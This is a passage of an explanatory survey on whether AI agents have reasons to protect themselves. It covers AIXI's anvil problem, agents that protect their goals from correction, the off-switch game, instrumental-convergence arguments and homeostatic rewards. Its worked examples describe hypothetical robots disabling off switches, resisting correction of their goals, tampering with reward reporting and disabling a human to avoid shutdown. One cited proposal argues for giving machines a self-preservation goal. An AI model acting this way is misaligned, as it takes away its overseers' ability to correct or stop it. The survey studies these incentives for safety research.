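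Martin and colleagues proved a general version of this for AIXI. Each time the agent survives a real risk, its belief shifts away from the true environment and towards one that is identical except that nothing in it can kill the agent. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying on the course it is actually following falls to zero, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it never jumps off a cliff, for example, it gets no evidence about jumping and may go on believing that a jump would be fatal. Similarly, a robot that hired the escort from the first day would learn nothing about crossing alone and would keep paying for the escort.

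The surviving robots could correct their estimates by looking over the side of the bridge and counting the wrecks. But they would have to recognise that the wrecks were machines like themselves and that the same thing could happen to them, which AIXI can't do.

### The anvil problem

AIXI can represent the possibility that its percepts will stop, but not the usual reason a real machine's percepts would stop, which is damage to the computer doing the calculating. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is running their mind. Similarly, in every environment AIXI considers, events can change what it sees and the rewards it receives, but not how it chooses. AIXI considers only environments that a program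 could produce. No program can produce AIXI's own choices exactly, so none of those environments contains AIXI.

*Anvil Problem*, an online reference entry, quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIXI and a computable version of it would sooner or later drop an anvil on themselves out of curiosity. The entry traces this to AIXI's definition, which assumes that the system will keep choosing the best action at every step up to its horizon, whatever happens to the machine.

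An agent needs a value for p to apply the condition pV > c, but AIXI can't work one out from what it knows about anvils and circuits. If it watches an anvil crush an identical computer, it receives a picture of a crushed computer and then its next percept, as usual. If its estimate of p stays near zero, it won't make even a small sacrifice to get out from under an anvil, however valuable its remaining work is. AIXI is less certain to drop an anvil on itself, since it would have to expect some gain from doing so, but failing to avoid one is already a serious flaw.

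One reply is to train the agent. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a discussion written partly as a dialogue, one speaker says that the right rewards should be enough to keep AIXI from harm, without any change to its beliefs. Another objects that punishment would come too late once AIXI had destroyed itself. Hutter's suggestion avoids this problem by having a person watch AIXI and lower its reward as it begins to lift the anvil. Parents teach toddlers to avoid hot stoves in much the same way. Because AIXI is an extremely good learner, it might generalise from anvils to hammers and perhaps to water. However, it would learn what its trainer disapproves of, not that its hardware can break, so it would have no reason to be careful if it became confident that nobody was watching.

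*Anvil Problem* also mentions a proposal to redefine how AIXI behaves after actions that it wouldn't have chosen. AIXI would keep working out what it would have done at each step and compare this with what its body actually did. Before giving it any powerful equipment, engineers would interfere with its circuits in small, harmless ways. AIXI would notice that its arm sometimes failed to do what it had chosen, and that this happened when somebody was touching a particular box. It could then predict that crushing the box would leave it with no control over the arm, and presumably very little reward. AIXI would therefore have a reason to protect the box, though it still wouldn't believe that the box was doing its thinking. This works only if the engineers interfere enough for AIXI to find the pattern.

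Other researchers have changed the agent more deeply. Wyeth and Hutter think well of reflective AIXI, which uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle to consider environments containing agents as powerful as itself. Its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat a chance to improve its own hardware. Self-AIXI is uncertain about both its environment and its own future choices, and has to predict them. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest, modelling the agent as just a set of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to include every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is very useful. Ring and Orseau took a smaller step in an earlier paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which studied agents like AIXI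 whose code the environment could read and overwrite.

The most direct change would be for AIXI to predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that it fails, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter show that it can fail to learn an environment as simple as one that repeats each action back as the next percept. The proof relies on a sequence of actions picked to cause trouble, which joint AIXI might never choose itself. They also show that joint AIXI does learn deterministic environments if the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

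The problem arises partly from starting with AIXI, which lacks a self-model. The designers of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine give it one, in the form of axioms about its own hardware. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) uses a framework that, like AIXI's, leaves out the agent's physical implementation, but he points out that an agent could usefully include its implementation in the model it learns and then work out what would happen if that implementation changed. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to such designs, one thing any agent in the physical world must do is reason about itself as another physical system, with parts that can change.

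### When an agent protects its goals

An anvil that falls on an agent's computer affects its future actions by breaking the machine that chooses them, but changing the agent's program can affect them just as much. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) treat both as kinds of self-modification. Their examples include a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its own code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. They asked exactly when an agent will protect its utility function, as Omohundro had argued it would.

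They imagine an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives full marks to everything. Suppose it has 100 games left, with a point for each win. If it keeps its present goal it expects to win 60. If it changes the goal it will stop caring about its moves and win perhaps 5. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

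| Agent | How it evaluates the change | Keep the goal | Change the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 60 | 100 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will play as before | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, knowing it will play differently | 60 | 5 | Refuses |

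The hedonistic agent changes its utility function because it will then count every game as a success. Everitt and colleagues warn that it may afterwards pursue only its own survival, so that it can keep accumulating utility, and that it could be hard to stop. They also allow that it might be indifferent to being shut down, and they don't settle what determines the outcome. It probably depends on whether the new utility function assigns maximum utility to time when the agent is switched off. If it does, shutdown doesn't reduce the agent's utility. If utility stops accumulating at shutdown, every further hour of operation adds to the total, and the agent has the same reason to avoid death as Martin and colleagues' agent with positive rewards.

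The ignorant agent doesn't want to change its goal, but it sees no harm in doing so because it expects to keep choosing actions in the same way. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents are typically of this kind when their designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself. AIXI is one example. An ignorant agent might accidentally damage its own circuits for the same reason that AIXI might ignore an anvil.

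Only the realistic agent protects its goal. Hibbard had already proved that an agent keeps its utility function if it modifies itself only when this brings a strict improvement. But under that condition an ignorant agent keeps its utility function too, because it sees no improvement in changing. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that a realistic agent will make only changes that leave it acting just as well by its original goal, even if it settles ties at random. It could accept a faster version of its program, for example, if the new version chose equally good moves.

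Omohundro's argument holds for agents that foresee the effects of a modification and judge them by their present goals. The proof assumes this foresight, which a real agent would have to learn. The proof also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess player wouldn't tamper with its utility function, but if that function counted the wins that the chess program reported, the player might still tamper with the program.

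The ability to predict the effects of damage and changes to itself keeps the realistic agent from harming itself by accident, but it can also make the agent hard to correct. Suppose its designers discover that they should have rewarded interesting games as well as wins. The agent predicts that after the correction it would win only 50 games out of 100, which is a loss of 10 points under its present goal, so it has reason to resist. Similarly, an agent meant to refine its goals by learning might modify itself to stop learning.

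### The off-switch game

The simplest way for people to correct an agent is to switch it off. A parcel robot with a fixed utility function treats a person who might do this much as it treats a storm, as a risk to its remaining work. Suppose the robot has 100 points of work left, the chance that the person will press the switch is 0.1, and disabling the switch would lower the robot's score by 4 points. The robot will disable the switch, because that avoids an expected loss of 10 points.

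*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a design that gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Earlier work by Nate Soares and others had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Unlike in the usual model, the robot in this paper tries to maximise value for a human and is uncertain what that human values. If the human presses the switch, the robot can infer that its plan was probably bad.

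Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot doesn't know which it is, but the human does. The robot can act at once without giving the human a chance to stop it, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait with the switch in working order:

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch itself off: 0

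wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human will allow the action if it is good and veto it if it is bad. The robot gains 6 points compared with switching itself off and 8 compared with acting at once, so its incentive to wait is the smaller of these, 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is fairly confident that the action is good. If the chance of +10 were 0.8, acting at once would be worth 4 points, but waiting would be worth 8.

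The robot still protects itself. Lightning might disable it as surely as the switch would, but a strike gives no evidence about whether the plan is good. If the robot expects 8 points from waiting, it should sacrifice up to 0.8 points to remove a 10 per cent chance of a lightning strike, while leaving the switch as it is. Its reason to survive still comes entirely from what it expects to achieve, and a veto from an informed human lowers that expectation.

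The result depends on the human's judgement. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth half as much as acting. In the case with a 0.8 chance of success, waiting is worth 2 points and acting is worth 4, so the robot disables the switch. In the original case, waiting is worth −1, so the robot switches itself off. The robot makes the same choices if its designers model the human as a random part of the environment.

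Most people's judgement is neither perfect nor random. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. With a 0.8 chance of success, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting at once if the human is wrong less than a third of the time. If the robot becomes 99 per cent sure of its plan, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it will disable the switch if the human is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. Even if the human is never wrong, waiting gains only 0.2 points, and a delay that reduced the payoff by 0.3 would outweigh that gain. If the robot is certain that the plan is good, any chance of a mistaken veto gives it a reason to disable the switch.

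Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the value of its action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve an action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The product σ² × E[π′] measures what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and |μ| × Pr(C) measures what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example of a robot that shouldn't wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's estimate of what it should do is good enough, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

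In the paper's simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between a robot so certain that it won't let an irrational human switch it off and one so uncertain that it keeps asking and gets little done.

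*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the game more realistic by having the human communicate a preference, from which the robot estimates the value of its action. The conclusion is similar. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone. Uncertainty is not always enough, since the robot that was 99 per cent sure would still disable the switch if the human was wrong one time in twenty.

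In the original game, the human is also the robot's only source of information about whether the action is good, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as an important limitation. Suppose the robot could find out by reading the human's old emails, without losing any points. It could disable the switch, read the emails and act only if the action was worth +10. This would be worth 6 points, the same as waiting for a human who never makes mistakes and more than waiting for one who makes any.

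## How many goals imply self-preservation

A courier robot with parcels to deliver has a reason to protect itself even if nobody has assigned any value to its survival. Several writers on AI make the much broader claim that almost any goal would give an agent such a reason. The robot's condition for protecting itself is pV > c, where V is the value it can still gain by carrying on. These writers expect V to be large enough to meet this condition for most goals.

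Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* opens with a chess-playing robot, which most people would think harmless. Clark (2026) quotes the passage in *The Veto Variable*, a paper on people's power to override AI systems. Omohundro predicts that without special precautions the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety, though nobody programmed it to do any of this. But a drive in his sense is a default that holds unless designers explicitly counteract it, for example by deducting a thousand points whenever the robot interferes with its off switch. If the robot then let people turn it off, that wouldn't refute him, because a fair test of his claim needs a system whose designers took no such precautions.

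Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation first, arguing that an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future" can often advance it by surviving. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice its reasons to pursue such means.

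The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal about the future.
2. If it keeps working, its own actions will make the goal likelier.
3. It knows this.
4. Protecting itself costs less than it expects to gain.

An agent for which all four premises hold has a reason to protect itself, whatever its goal. But the argument depends on every premise, and each one fails for some goals or agents.

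### Goals that break a premise

A goal may take only a little more time to achieve. A robot that has to sort 100 letters and has sorted 99 needs to survive for another second or two. After that, survival is no use to it unless it is unsure whether it sorted the letters correctly and has a reason to check.

An agent's own actions may also make no difference to its goal. If a second program is already forecasting floods just as well, the first can stop without anyone losing a forecast. The agent may even be in the way. Suppose a robot's goal is that nobody and nothing disturbs the birds on an island, and the robot is the only thing disturbing them. It would do best to switch itself off. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), gives the extreme case of an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence and which gets the chance to do so immediately. (Some designers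 have deliberately given shutdown a value, with results that depend on how they rank it.)

It isn't always obvious whether survival helps with a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Suppose a robot's goal is to visit all ten towns in a county, but it only has enough fuel to reach one. Continuing would bring it one town closer without making success more likely. The robot has a reason to survive the trip if it gets a point for each town, but not if it gets points only for visiting all ten.

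Some agents have no model of themselves, so their planning doesn't account for how survival would help them. An ordinary chess program considers only positions on the board, which don't include its being switched off. Omohundro's robot would therefore need a model of itself, as well as skill at chess, to try to prevent its own shutdown.

The least obvious problem is what an agent gives up to protect itself. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent called Sia has the sole goal of bringing you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that something would be useful to have with the claim that it is rational to pursue. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably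 fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also suggests treating the two claims separately.

Sia still has some reason to protect herself in the milk example. Suppose she loses a point for every minute you wait, and 100 points if she crashes on the way. If the chance of a crash is 1 per cent, she won't spend ten minutes fitting armour, because that would lose 10 points to avoid an expected loss of 1. But she will spend a second stepping out of the way of a lorry. A short errand therefore gives her reason to take only quick precautions, which is compatible with Bostrom's claim that agents would care about survival "to some degree".

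These examples show that some goals don't imply much self-preservation, but listing more examples wouldn't show how rare such goals are. Gallow proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour one action and infinitely many favour the other. Claiming that "most" goals favour survival therefore requires a way to compare these infinite collections.

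### The coffee dispute

Before anyone had made such a comparison, AI researchers argued about single examples. Yann LeCun, who published *Don't Fear the Terminator* with Anthony Zador in 2019, held that a machine would have a survival drive only if somebody built one in. Stuart Russell had long argued the opposite, saying that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which Russell described a simple model of an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the agent will necessarily press the button, with no hatred, desire for power or "built-in survival instinct", and called this a simple mathematical observation.

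If the coffee is worth 1 point and the human has a one in a thousand chance of switching the agent off, pressing the button is worth 1 point and not pressing it is worth 0.999, so the agent presses it. But this assumes that pressing the button has no drawbacks. If it delays the coffee and the delay reduces the reward by 1 per cent, pressing is worth 0.99, so the agent leaves the human alone. Deducting even 0.002 points for harming a person would have the same effect.

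Russell's example refutes the claim that self-protection requires a built-in drive, because the agent protects itself even though its designers rewarded it only for coffee. LeCun could accept this and still doubt that engineers would build a machine with such a narrow goal. Russell could reply that the deduction has to be large enough for every situation the machine meets. If the human had a 10 per cent chance of switching it off, for example, a deduction of 0.002 points would no longer be enough.

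Russell's argument doesn't assume that machines have human-like instincts, so the two men need not disagree about that. They disagree about whether a machine without a survival instinct is therefore safe to switch off, which depends on the goals people give it and on what it can do to stop them. Alexander Turner, who was working on a theory of such incentives, often agreed with Russell and Bengio in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence* and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he found confusion throughout and worried that the debate might disorient a newcomer.

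### A count of outcomes

Turner's theory uses a count of goals instead of a single example. Suppose a robot can go left or right. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a hall that leads to a library, a kitchen and a garden, and it can stay in any of these three forever. It has four possible final outcomes: off, library, kitchen and garden.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the values 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the four outcomes, one to each. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so it is the best outcome in one case in four. In the other 18, the robot does better by going right. The particular values don't matter, as long as one is higher than the rest. If the hall led to 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in one case in a hundred.

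*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. It takes any set of rewards and considers every way of rearranging them among the possible states. In the paper's sense, "most" reward functions favour an action if it is better in at least as many of these rearrangements as it is worse. The paper compares this to a vote. Whenever going left is better, swapping the rewards for "off" and, say, "library" makes going right better, so going left can't win the vote. It loses because there are also rearrangements in which the kitchen or the garden is best.

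One example is the video game Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. If a ghost catches the player, the game is over, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal under most ways of rewarding these outcomes, even though few of those reward schemes resemble the game's real scoring.

The theorem makes several assumptions about the agent and its environment:

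- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action.
- Rewards belong to states.
- The agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so what happens on the way to its final state doesn't matter.
- It always finds the best course of action.
- Shutdown is a state it can never leave.

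The unlimited future makes a large difference. An agent that cares only about its next step compares "off" with "hall", not with the rooms beyond it. If the rewards for all the states come independently from the same distribution, each of the two is equally likely to be better, so the agent chooses "off" half the time. It also matters that shutdown is permanent. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent may pass through a state without preferring to stay there. If the owner always switches the robot back on the next morning, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to avoid the switch, though it might still do so to avoid losing a night's work.

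The count also depends on how many shutdown outcomes the robot can choose between. Suppose it can shut down in the hall, the kitchen or the garden, and each is a separate final outcome. It then has three ways to be off and three ways to stay on, so shutdown is best in half the cases. In the theorem, shutdown is best less often than staying on because it usually leaves the agent fewer outcomes to choose from.

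Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are often only partly visible and that trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result covers any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, including one that often makes mistakes. It requires the agent's behavior to change accordingly when the outcomes it values change. A robot that always shuts down on request, whatever its other goals, doesn't meet this condition. Clark also describes a 2023 paper in which Krakovna and Kramar argue that an agent that learns a goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. That result is also a formal argument, not an experiment on trained systems.

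A more serious limitation is that the theorem counts every rearrangement equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. If they give the 10 to "off", the robot shuts down, and the other 18 assignments are irrelevant. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but their theorem doesn't show how hard.

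### Gallow's even odds

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He still concludes that we shouldn't think the agent more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival. This seems to contradict the count at the fork, where the robot stayed on in three cases out of four.

He assigns a value to each "world", meaning a complete way things could turn out. He assumes that every world has the same expected value, that a world's actual value is equally likely to be a given amount above or below it, and that learning one world's value gives no information about the others. He then proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other.

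To see why this differs from the earlier count, suppose the robot can still go right, but a revolving door then sends it to the library, the kitchen or the garden at random. Going right is now worth the average of the three rooms, which is as likely to be above the value of "off" as below it, so the robot goes right half the time. If the robot can choose its room, going right is worth as much as the best of the three, which exceeds the value of "off" three times out of four. Both calculations use random values, but Turner and colleagues get their majority because staying on leaves the agent with a choice.

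Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later in decisions with several stages. He denies that this is the same as a bias towards survival, though he accepts that the two may overlap in particular decisions. A bias towards more choices can even favour an option that ends in the robot's destruction. Suppose the robot can either spend forever locked in a vault or have one day of freedom, with three ways to spend it, before its owner scraps it. If each of the four outcomes has its own random value, the robot chooses the day of freedom three times out of four.

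Gallow also uses a different standard for convergence. He asks whether an agent with n options has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a particular one. In an online discussion of the paper, he said that random desires are as likely to favour any plan that preserves the agent as any other plan. The robot at the fork has four plans: shut down, go to the library, go to the kitchen or go to the garden. Each has a one in four chance of being best, so no single plan for staying on is more likely to be best than shutdown. But to predict whether the robot will shut down, we need to add up the chances of the three plans that keep it running. Together they have a three in four chance of including the best plan.

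Gallow did find one bias that could favour shutdown. If the values follow a bell curve, an agent is more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. He measures this by squaring the probability of each possible outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root:

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

An action with one certain outcome scores 1, while an action with four equally likely outcomes scores 1/2. Averaging over four outcomes tends to cancel out very good and very bad values, so an uncertain action is less likely to be the best or worst option.

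Suppose a robot can shut down, which has one certain outcome, or choose between two jobs, each of which has four equally likely outcomes. Shutdown is the best option about 40 per cent of the time, and each job about 30 per cent. Shutdown is therefore the most likely single choice, but the robot stays on about 60 per cent of the time. Gallow suggests that keeping a highly novel and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life. With only two actions, however, the bias towards the more certain option disappears, and each action is equally likely to be best.

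### Replies from Tarsney and Clark

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in the claim that Gallow criticises. He makes weaker assumptions about random goals, namely that no outcome is more likely than another to have a given value, that no set of values is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that the values are independent or follow a bell curve.

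Tarsney then compares what an agent can bring about if it survives with what happens if it doesn't. Once the agent is gone, it can't influence what happens next, so only one set of probabilities is possible. If it survives, it could get those same probabilities by doing nothing, and it can usually get others by acting.

For example, suppose a neighbour has a 30 per cent chance of delivering a parcel if the courier robot is off. If the robot is on, it can stand still and leave the chance at 30 per cent, raise it to 90 per cent by setting out with the parcel, or lower it to 5 per cent by hiding the parcel. The robot therefore benefits from being on whether its goal is to get the parcel delivered or to prevent delivery, and gains nothing only if its goals don't depend on whether the parcel is delivered.

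This argument doesn't depend on a majority of goals, because the robot can never do worse by surviving. But it assumes that standing still has exactly the same effects as being off, which Tarsney acknowledges is an idealisation. A robot that stands still uses electricity, and its owner may wait for it to deliver the parcel instead of asking the neighbour.

Tarsney's argument doesn't apply if the agent cares whether it is on. Gallow thinks real decisions involve worlds described in enough detail to include the agent's choice of action. "Robot off, parcel delivered" and "robot idle, parcel delivered" are then different worlds, and a random agent may prefer either. The agent can no longer get every outcome of being off by staying on. If staying on gives it more worlds to choose between, staying on will still be better, but only in a majority of cases. Tarsney's stronger result seems right for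 agents that care about parcels and not about themselves. These probably include most of the agents people would want to build.

How much such an agent will risk to survive depends on its goal. Suppose the two robots can avoid shutdown only by accepting a chance p of an outcome worth nothing to them. The robot that wants the parcel delivered gets 0.3 if it shuts down and 0.9 if it stays on, so it accepts the risk when

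(1 − p) × 0.9 > 0.3

The robot that wants the parcel delivered will therefore accept any risk below about 67 per cent. The robot that wants it undelivered already gets 0.7 from shutting down, and staying on raises this only to 0.95, so it will accept a risk of up to about 26 per cent. Both goals imply self-preservation, but the first gives the robot a reason to take much larger risks.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the others equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a value of 1 and the fourth a value of 0. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a value of 1 and the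 rest 0. Their expected values are:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent rules out the outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent promotes the one it likes. We can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Many decisions about survival are like this. A robot might have to choose between hiding in a bunker, where it is safe but can do little except prevent one disaster, and staying in the street, where it can do more good by its own standards but may be run over. Knowing that survival is generally useful isn't enough to predict which it will choose.

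The predictions become stronger if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would then be willing to take large risks to gain that power, unless they could already expect a very good outcome without it. In a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is dangerous and closes off other options, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the general argument. An agent might also dislike certain actions for their own sake, such as interfering with its switch, and that dislike could outweigh any advantage the actions bring.

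Clark replies to Gallow that if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, shutting it down earlier makes the goal less likely to be achieved, by definition. This argument doesn't use random goals, but it does assume that the agent regards its goal as settled and doesn't expect human intervention to correct its mistakes. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may prefer to let people decide whether to shut it down, as in the off-switch game.

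This shows that such an agent loses something by being switched off, but only if its goal requires continued operation, which isn't true of the robot with one letter left to sort. Clark also concedes that predicting behaviour requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction. Clark calls the loss a regret rather than an incentive if the agent can't do anything worthwhile about the switch.

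These arguments don't establish what goals real systems will have. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that these goals will be anything like random. A company might build agents that answer one question and stop, and these would rarely have a reason to protect themselves for more than a few minutes. Agents built to run a warehouse for ten years would nearly always have such a reason, even if the companies that built them had chosen their goals carefully.

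## Reasons to make survival a goal in its own right

An agent that runs a warehouse for ten years has good reason to keep itself working, but it may not plan far enough ahead to recognize this. Suppose a warehouse robot plans ten minutes ahead and passes its charger every half hour. With 25 minutes of power left, it drives past the charger because it foresees no problem in the next ten minutes. Fifteen minutes later, it foresees a flat battery, but it is 15 minutes from the charger and has only ten minutes of power. Its designers can prevent this by giving battery charge a value of its own, so that the robot counts recharging as an immediate gain.

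### Agents that keep themselves in balance

Hunger does much the same for animals, which eat long before they are in danger of starving. Biologists use the word homeostasis for the way a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within the range it needs to stay alive. A homeostatic agent is an artificial version, which gets its reward from keeping such quantities near a set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for the reward. They first define a "drive", which measures how far the agent is from its set points:

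drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = drive before the action − drive after it

Here h₁ is the present level of one quantity, h₁* is its set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive rises with distance. Suppose a robot has a battery set point of 60 per cent, with n = 4 and m = 2. If the battery is its only need, the drive is the square of the distance from 60. Charging from 40 to 50 per cent reduces the drive from 400 to 100, which gives a reward of 300. The reward is 100 for charging from 50 to 60 and −100 for charging from 60 to 70, so the robot has reason to stop at the set point. If its motor is also 30 degrees too hot, charging from 40 to 50 gives a reward of only about 79, while cooling by ten degrees gives about 419, so the robot should cool down first.

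Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising this reward is the same as staying close to the set points, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Suppose the robot lets its battery fall from 60 to 10 per cent and then recharges it to 60. It loses 2,500 points and then regains them. If all steps count equally, the total is zero, the same as if it had stayed at 60, so the robot could come close to failure without lowering its total reward. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total is −2,500 + 0.9 × 2,500 = −250, and staying at 60 is better.

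Their reward also helps with the problem that an agent can't learn from its own death. Even a small departure from the set point is penalized, so the agent gets a warning it can survive. In one simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge and took 1,500 steps each. Most drifted towards the set point, and none was ever more than 61 units away. Whether that is close enough depends on the machine. A battery with a set point of 60 and a starting charge of 30, for example, would be flat when it was 60 units away.

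Keramati and Gutkin were modelling animals and chose a formula that fits how animals behave. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, instead derives a reward from the aim of surviving as many steps as possible. The chance of surviving several steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one, whereas learning programs normally maximise a sum. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the reward is:

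reward at each step = log(chance of surviving that step)

If the chances are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the agent survives all three steps with probability 0.405, and the logarithms of these chances add up to the logarithm of 0.405. Yoshida shows that when the agent doesn't know which chances it will face, the expected reward is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability. Suppose one plan gives a 50 per cent chance of survival and another is equally likely to give 90 or 20 per cent. The second is better for survival, at 55 per cent on average, but its average reward is −0.86, compared with −0.69 for the first, so the agent chooses the first.

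Yoshida tested the reward in a simulated world of nine squares containing food and poison, which the agent couldn't tell apart at first. Its battery fell by 1 point a step, and food restored 5. The chance of surviving a step was highest with the battery at 60, and eating poison halved that chance. The reward for the battery level was therefore −(battery − 60)²/1000, which is again a penalty for the squared distance from a set point. Agents that acted at random typically died within 25 steps. The learning agents lived longer as training went on, kept the battery near 60 and typically ate no poison.

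These rewards are never positive, so if the sum stopped at death, the agent could prefer to die, like Martin and colleagues' agent with negative rewards. Yoshida's derivation avoids this by summing the rewards over a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent dies.

Homeostatic rewards are a good way to protect machines that can't plan far ahead, but they don't require designers to value the machine's survival for its own sake. The designers can do the planning themselves and include charging as a means to the warehouse work, like the lawnmower's rule about its battery. The two designs differ when the warehouse closes, because a robot rewarded for its battery level still has reason to charge. If it gets no other reward, it never had any reason to move boxes. A very simple robot may not be able to tell that its work has ended, but its owner can unplug it. More capable machines can work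 out when charging is worthwhile.

### Machines with a stake in their own condition

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, make a more ambitious case for homeostasis. They observe that people who treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals rarely ask whose goals these are. They think an intelligent agent in a changing and unpredictable world should have "its own meta-goal of self-preservation". They propose using soft robotics, the construction of robots from flexible materials, to build machines that regulate their own condition as living bodies do. Such machines might have an equivalent of feelings, which would help them evaluate their actions, and they would function better in a wider range of environments.

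Vulnerability might help by forcing a robot to distinguish between objects it could otherwise treat alike. A soft hand that tears has to tell a cactus from a cushion, while a steel gripper can safely close on either. The argument that a survival goal would make a robot's goals its own seems weaker, because a designer who gives a robot the goal of surviving has chosen its goal just as much as one who gives it the goal of delivering parcels. *Self-Concern Across Scales*, which defends the proposal, offers a different test, on which a system's own goals are physical states that it needs in order to keep functioning. But a courier robot needs a charged battery whether or not its designers make survival a goal in its own right, so it could pass this test with self-preservation only as a subgoal.

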